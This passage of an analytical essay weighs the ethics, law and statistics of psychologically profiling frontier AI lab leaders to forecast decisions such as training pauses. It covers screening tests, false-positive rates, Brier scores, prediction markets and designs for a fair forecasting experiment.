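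The headline's other basis was a remark that Landymore repeats from someone who had known Altman at the start-up incubator Y Combinator and who died in 2013. He reportedly called Altman a "sociopath", without qualification, in a private warning to a friend that became public second-hand more than a decade later. Landymore reports no clinical examination behind either remark, and "sociopath" is not a formal diagnosis in the manual that American psychiatrists use.

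A careless profiler could now count each publication that repeats the label as a separate source, then mistake the answers of a language model trained on those publications for new evidence.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) treated the same reporting as a question of trust. It quoted the New Yorker's description of staff memos that alleged deceptions and manipulations. This version is much more useful to forecasters, because they can compare an alleged deception with documents from the time. They should also consider that Sutskever and Amodei, who both contributed to the memos, went on to found companies that compete with OpenAI. Altman responded to the investigation in a blog post, according to AI Directory.

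The introduction to Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* mentions that attackers also targeted Altman's home that month. It gives no evidence that the label had anything to do with the attacks, but they are reason enough to keep anything about where an executive lives or travels out of a profile.

### Screening leaders for dangerous traits

Some people would go further and test leaders directly. Althaus and Baumann (2020) propose this in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, an influential essay from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. A similar person in control of advanced AI might do permanent harm. Because a clever manipulator can lie on a questionnaire, they want tests that are hard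 to fake, perhaps using brain scans, and compare them to security clearances. They acknowledge that a government could use such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths, and that it may be unfair to judge people by traits they cannot change instead of by their conduct.

Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, suggests screening politicians and AI lab staff for malevolence, and thinks a noisy test is probably better than none. William McAuliffe, who wrote a doctorate on measuring such traits, replied that the measures that are hardest to fake are much noisier. Improving them might require something as invasive as collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online.

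Michael Watkins, a business school professor, made a similar proposal in IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), published the day OpenAI announced Altman's return. He noted that the American military already assesses the people who handle nuclear weapons. His sample questionnaire, which he offers only as an illustration, covers impulsiveness and empathy but also mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. One of the anxiety items is "I worry a lot about making mistakes", a trait many people would want in the head of a frontier lab. A real test with questions like these would exclude people for being ill, whether or not they were dangerous, and would give executives a reason to avoid treatment.

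Even an accurate test would wrongly flag many people. Harris cites estimates that lie detectors are 77% to 95% accurate. Suppose a test for psychopathy matched the top of that range, correctly classifying 95% of psychopaths and 95% of everyone else. *What is malevolence?*, another essay from the same movement, puts the prevalence of psychopathy at about 2% or more. If 20 of 1,000 candidates were psychopaths, the test would catch 19 of them but also flag 49 other people, so 72% of those flagged would not be psychopaths. With 77% accuracy, the figure would be about 94%.

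Supporters can reply that psychopaths are more common near the top. If 10% of candidates were psychopaths, the better test would be wrong about only a third of those it flagged. Supporters can also say that rejecting 49 good candidates is tolerable when very few people hold the job and one terrible choice could be irreversible, since the rejected candidates can still have good careers.

That argument is reasonable for a new appointment but much weaker for a sitting chief executive. The label would follow him for life, his successor might be worse, and directors who wanted him out for other reasons could use the result as an excuse. Somebody also has to choose the pass mark, and *What is malevolence?* stresses that these traits lie on a continuum and that the usual cut-offs are fairly arbitrary. Anyone skilled enough to fool the test could cite the result as proof of good character.

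### What the law allows

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Goldwater proved this because Ginzburg had doctored his evidence. An honest forecaster faces much less legal risk. Unlike "Amodei has a personality disorder", "There is a 20% chance that Anthropic will halt training" is not a factual claim about Amodei's mind.

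English law protects publishers less, which matters for anyone writing about Hassabis, whose company is based in London. The publisher usually has to prove that a damaging statement is true, or show that it was an honest opinion or that publishing it was in the public interest. Defending a claim can be expensive even if the publisher wins.

Data protection law can apply to a profile built entirely from public sources. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling to include using software to predict a person's behaviour, and it gives extra protection to information about health. An analyst in Berlin who scored Altman's interviews would probably have to comply, though exemptions for journalism and academic work vary by country. A university study is therefore more likely to be exempt than profiles that a consultancy sells to investors. The United States has no comparable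 federal law, and California's privacy act exempts most publicly available information.

### Manipulation and the case for scrutiny

A profile that helps the public anticipate a leader also helps people who want to pressure him. Carter used the CIA's studies to manage Begin and Sadat, which most people would consider a good cause. But suppose a profile showed convincingly that Amodei's greatest fear was that reckless people would build powerful AI first. A rival or a foreign intelligence service could plant a false report of a breakthrough elsewhere to talk him out of pausing development. They could rehearse the approach on a language-model persona. Dekleva also warns in *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* that a controversial profile can expose the profiler to lawsuits, hacking and harassment.

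However, people with this much power should expect strangers to study them. The judges in Goldwater's case ruled in his favour, but they also held that a presidential candidate invites scrutiny of his whole life, including his mental health, because a president controls weapons of mass destruction. Lab leaders do not run for office, which arguably makes scrutiny more important because the public cannot vote them out. At Meta, other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg either.

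The critic Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus wants outsiders to review such decisions. His proposal would be just as sensible whatever Altman's personality. The public therefore has a much stronger claim to know about a lab leader's promises, decisions and conflicts of interest than about the leader's psychology.

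### Rules for a profiler

Lesaca would keep the ban on remote diagnosis but let psychiatrists comment on well-documented behaviour if they disclosed their sources and said they had not examined the person. He would also prefer panels to individual commentators. These are sensible rules, but his examples of permissible comment include "disinhibition" and "cognitive slippage", which most readers would take as a diagnosis. A forecaster can be stricter and describe only dated acts and statements, in ordinary words.

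A profile should cover what leaders have said and done in their jobs, and leave out their health, families and homes. Profilers should ask the same questions about every lab, disclose any shares they own and any personal grievances, and send the factual parts to the leader's office for correction before publishing. They should also publish their forecasts as probabilities with deadlines, so that a misjudged leader can eventually use the forecasts' accuracy scores to show the error.

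These practices don't solve the problem of consent. None of the five leaders has agreed to be profiled, but waiting for their permission would let them veto criticism. Manipulation is even harder to prevent, because if a profiler withheld the passages on what would make a leader give way, nobody could check the reasoning behind the forecast. Profilers also can't control how others use what they publish. If a report says that an executive contradicted himself on four dated occasions, a journalist could write a headline calling him a sociopath.

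## What a profile could add to a forecast

Even a profile that respects those limits is worth making only if it improves a forecast. The evidence so far supports starting with how often the event happens and what the company stands to lose, then adjusting the estimate for the leader's record, usually only slightly.

### Six steps to a forecast

The analyst first defines the event precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it happened. An example is "If a rival frontier lab announces that it has halted all training of its most capable models, this lab will announce a similar halt within 14 days." OpenAI's August pause would not have met this question's condition, because the company kept some training going.

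Next, the analyst should write down a rule for including comparable cases before counting any, since the labs' own incidents in 2026 gave a pause rate of two out of two or two out of three, depending on whether Anthropic's was included. A common correction for such small numbers adds one imaginary pause and one imaginary non-pause, which changes these rates to 75% and 60%. Neither rate is very reliable, but the correction keeps the analyst from treating a pause as certain because of two cases. The analyst then allows for this lab's incentives. A lab that is short of cash has more to lose from a halt than most.

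The third step is to judge how much discretion the leader has. If there is an even chance that he will make the decision himself, his record should move the forecast about half as far. The adjustment should be smaller for Hassabis, whom Alphabet can overrule, than for Musk.

Somebody else, who should not know what the analyst expects, then scores the leader's record for a sign the analyst has defined in advance, such as "in the past five years, the leader has at least twice kept a published promise that had become expensive". To learn how often the sign accompanies a halt, the team also has to score the leaders in the comparable cases, using only records from before each decision.

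The fifth step is to adjust the forecast, and the last is to publish it with a date and score it after the deadline. The analyst has to score every forecast, including embarrassing misses of the kind Immelman left out of his own review.

### What the adjustment is worth

Suppose a team finds 100 comparable cases, in which the lab halted in 20 and carried on in 80. These figures are invented, because no such collection exists. The leader's record showed the sign in 12 of the 20 halts (60%) and in 32 of the other 80 cases (40%).

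Chance of a halt with the sign = 12 ÷ (12 + 32) = 27%

Chance of a halt without the sign = 8 ÷ (8 + 48) = 14%

A forecaster who knows only the base rate would say 20% every time. The expected Brier scores are:

Without the profile: (20 × 0.80² + 80 × 0.20²) ÷ 100 = 0.160

With the profile: (12 × 0.73² + 32 × 0.27² + 8 × 0.86² + 48 × 0.14²) ÷ 100 = 0.156

Luck can easily hide a gain that small. The number of independent questions needed to confirm it is roughly:

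Questions = (2.8 × spread ÷ gain)²

Detecting a gain of 0.0042 (the figure before rounding) would take about 1,200 questions, calculated as (2.8 × 0.052 / 0.0042)². The 0.052 is the standard deviation, across questions, of the gap between the two forecasters' squared errors. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Testing a more informative sign would take far fewer questions.

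| | Weaker sign | Stronger sign |
|---|---|---|
| How often the sign appears when the lab halts | 60% | 75% |
| How often it appears when the lab carries on | 40% | 25% |
| Forecast with the sign | 27% | 43% |
| Forecast without the sign | 14% | 8% |
| Expected Brier score (0.160 without a profile) | 0.156 | 0.132 |
| Independent questions needed | About 1,200 | About 210 |

The five crises since 2023 included eight decisions that an outsider could have forecast. At that rate, collecting 210 such decisions would take almost 80 years, and collecting 1,200 would take about 450.

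Even the weaker sign may be unrealistically strong. The odds of a halt are 2.25 times as high with it as without it. In Malmendier and Tate's large sample of companies, the odds of an acquisition were only 1.65 times as high under overconfident chief executives as under others. The example also assumes that the leader makes the decision alone. If there is an even chance that somebody else decides, the forecasts should be about 24% and 17%. That would cut the gain to a quarter of its size and raise the number of questions to nearly 5,000.

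The gain is small because the adjustments are small. If the adjusted forecasts are right on average, the Brier score improves by the average squared adjustment, so moving every forecast by ten points improves it by only 0.01. An advantage that small takes many questions to detect. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that over 100 questions with roughly even odds, a forecaster who is always ten points off still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities.

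An analyst can also make a forecast worse by relying too heavily on a profile. Suppose he finds the weaker sign so convincing that he forecasts 40% when it is present and 10% when it is absent. His expected score is 0.164, which is worse than if he had ignored the leader altogether. This is a serious risk with a vivid biography, because a reader can't tell from a good story how far to move a probability.

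In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) measured what executives' words add to public information. They compared 109 earnings calls that came before a company corrected its published accounts with 218 calls by similar companies that made no such correction. A program that read the transcripts ranked the company with the coming correction above a comparison company 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A program that used only public facts, such as size, losses and a change of auditor, did so 65% of the time. Combining the two brought no detectable improvement, but the sample may have been too small to detect a useful one.

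The program did about as well on the companies' calls from two or three years earlier as on the last call before the accounting correction. It had apparently learned to recognise a kind of company, not signs of a coming correction. An analyst who finds that Altman's language "predicts" OpenAI's pauses should check whether facts about OpenAI would have predicted them too. The comparison is a little unfair to profilers, because managers often don't know about an accounting error, whereas a leader usually knows what he intends.

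### What else a forecaster could consult

If people are already betting on the question, the forecaster should start from the market price instead of the base rate, but should not treat the price as an exact probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on the betting exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices on political events stayed too close to 50%. A political contract trading at 70 cents a week before the outcome had about an 83% chance of paying out. The study had no separate category for decisions by AI companies, so nobody knows whether the same correction applies to them.

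Traders also choose the questions that interest them. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* attracted about $319,000 in trades. A question about what Anthropic would do after a containment failure that may never happen is less likely to attract traders.

Some traders know more about a lab's plans than a profiler could learn from public records. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information in bets on sites such as Polymarket. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the exchanges have courted people with inside information because their bets make prices more accurate. A profile would add almost nothing to a price set by someone who already knew the lab's decision. It is more useful for questions about next year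 that even insiders can't answer yet.

A lab's published safety framework should be a better guide to its decisions than its leader's character, and OpenAI's was in August 2026. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments made companies' decisions difficult to predict. A company that adopted every best practice found in any of the 12 would have scored only 54%, three times the median score.

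Legal duties are more precise, at least about disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give large developers 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). When one of these laws clearly covers an incident, a forecaster can judge it very likely that the lab will report it to the authorities, even without knowing who runs the lab.

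It is hard to know what California’s AI safety law covers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to the OpenAI hack that summer. Compliance is also uncertain. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI did not publish risk assessments that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The rules are still changing, and in November the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California’s choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

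Staff departures are harder to interpret. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI shortly before it disclosed its August pause, but people also leave for better jobs, and nobody has counted how often group resignations precede a policy change. Silence from the remaining staff proves little, because some may lack legal protection if they speak out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's law narrowed the group of employees its whistleblower protections cover.

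If a lab has faced the same situation before, what it did then is probably the best source. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared language-model personas of ordinary survey participants with the participants' real answers. They looked at lasting differences between people on particular questions, such as one person's unusual support for a certain policy. Personas that drew on long records of each person's traits and preferences recovered about a tenth of these differences, while the same person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Survey answers are not corporate decisions, but the result suggests that one previous pause may reveal more about a lab's next pause than a detailed record of its leader's values.

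A profile therefore seems most useful as a supplement to frameworks and laws where they leave a decision to someone's judgement. Anthropic's current policy, for example, makes any delay depend on how its leaders judge the company's lead and the risk of catastrophe. An analyst could collect every dated statement in which Amodei has assessed either one and see how readily he has called the lead real and the risk significant.

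### A fair test

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) shows how to run a forecasting contest in which no forecaster can benefit from hindsight. The researchers chose 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training predicted which projects would raise the most. All of them used the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the money raised so far. The researchers archived the predictions publicly before anyone knew the results.

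The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's. With only 30 projects, even that difference narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level. Averaging the two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67, so adding the weaker ranking made the best forecast worse. A test of profiles has to allow for the possibility that adding a profile also makes a forecast worse.

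For lab leaders, one team could write the profiles while another wrote the questions, without seeing each other's work. Forecasters should have to answer every question. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 can protect it by skipping any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A profile would be most valuable on those questions.

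The researchers would then seal the profiles. They could publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. This would let them prove later that nobody had rewritten the profile after the event, without revealing its contents beforehand.

Next they would divide the forecasters at random into three groups and give them all the same news, company rules and base rates. The first group would get nothing more. The second would also get the leader's sealed profile. The third, the shuffled-profile control, would get another leader's profile labeled with this leader's name. If a profile helps only by making people think harder, and not through what it records about the leader, the second and third groups will improve equally.

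Ahn and colleagues used a similar control, in which they compared the predictions for each person with somebody else's answers. Their personas' predictions accounted for 4.44% of the variation in how far people's own answers departed from the average. With the mismatched answers, the figure never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 attempts. The personas therefore contained information about individuals, but predicting the average answer for everybody was still more accurate.

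Shuffling is harder with famous people. A forecaster would notice if Zuckerberg's career appeared under Amodei's name, so the profiles should contain only scores and general tendencies. Removing names is not enough if language models make the forecasts. Efe and colleagues found that one model could identify the company behind 66% of transcripts with the names removed. Shuffling leaders also shuffles their companies, and a profile might improve forecasts only because it hints at the leader's lab. A fourth group could therefore receive a profile of another senior executive at the same lab.

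Prizes for coming first can also lead forecasters to misreport their probabilities. MacKay describes a World Cup forecasting contest in his university department. Leading with a few games to go, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he believed in to protect his lead, and won by 0.002, a margin he attributes to luck. Contestants in second or third place are tempted to gamble instead. Paying forecasters in proportion to their scores, with no extra reward for coming first, would remove both incentives.

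Asking one question per lab per month would produce 60 questions a year across the five labs. If the questions were independent, that would be enough to confirm the stronger sign in about three and a half years and the weaker one in 20. Most of the questions would have to be about ordinary decisions, and a profile could fail on those and still help in a crisis. The researchers should therefore report results on the crisis questions separately, even if there are too few to support a conclusion.

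### When leaders know that someone is scoring them

If a test succeeded, leaders would hear about it and might change their public statements to influence forecasts. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) applies this law to betting exchanges. Companies have already changed their language to influence how they are measured.

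In 2011 researchers published a list of words that count as negative in financial reports, and investors' software came to rely on it. In *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (NBER, 2020), Sean Cao and colleagues compared companies' use of those words with their use of near-synonyms that appeared only in an older, general dictionary. They found that companies that expected many machine readers cut the words on the new list but not the near-synonyms. The effect was small, about ten fewer negative words in a 10,000-word report for a typical difference in machine readership. Managers at these companies also sounded more positive and excited on earnings calls.

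Cao reports in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that the shift was stronger among companies that stood to gain more from it, such as those that needed outside finance. Frontier labs need a lot of outside finance. *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (2025), a later study by the business school professor Keren Bar-Hava, found that the tone of 108 reports from 27 large American firms grew steadily more positive between 2021 and 2024, even when results got worse. That doesn't prove the firms were writing for software, but anyone who took the tone at face value would have been misled.

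The scores described earlier would be just as easy to manipulate. The invented chief executive used 48 words like "absolutely", and her complexity score of 0.52 classed her as a black-and-white thinker. If her press office replaced 13 of those words with words like "possibly", she would score 0.65 and count as unusually open-minded. A lab that expected regulators to read such profiles would have good reason to do this.

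An analyst can rely on text from before the scoring became known, though it will gradually go out of date. Acts that require sacrifice are safer evidence, because a leader who wants a high score for keeping promises that are hard to keep has to keep some of them. Keeping the scoring rules secret would also help, but only until the first results came out, and leaders couldn't challenge the method in the meantime.

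Leaders could also respond to the forecast itself. The Kickstarter projects depended on thousands of backers, who were unlikely to read the predictions or act on them together. But Amodei could read that he has a 20% chance of joining a pause and decide to prove the forecaster wrong, or tell his board that nobody expects him to stop. Researchers could avoid this by sealing the forecasts as well, but then the public would see them only after the decision.
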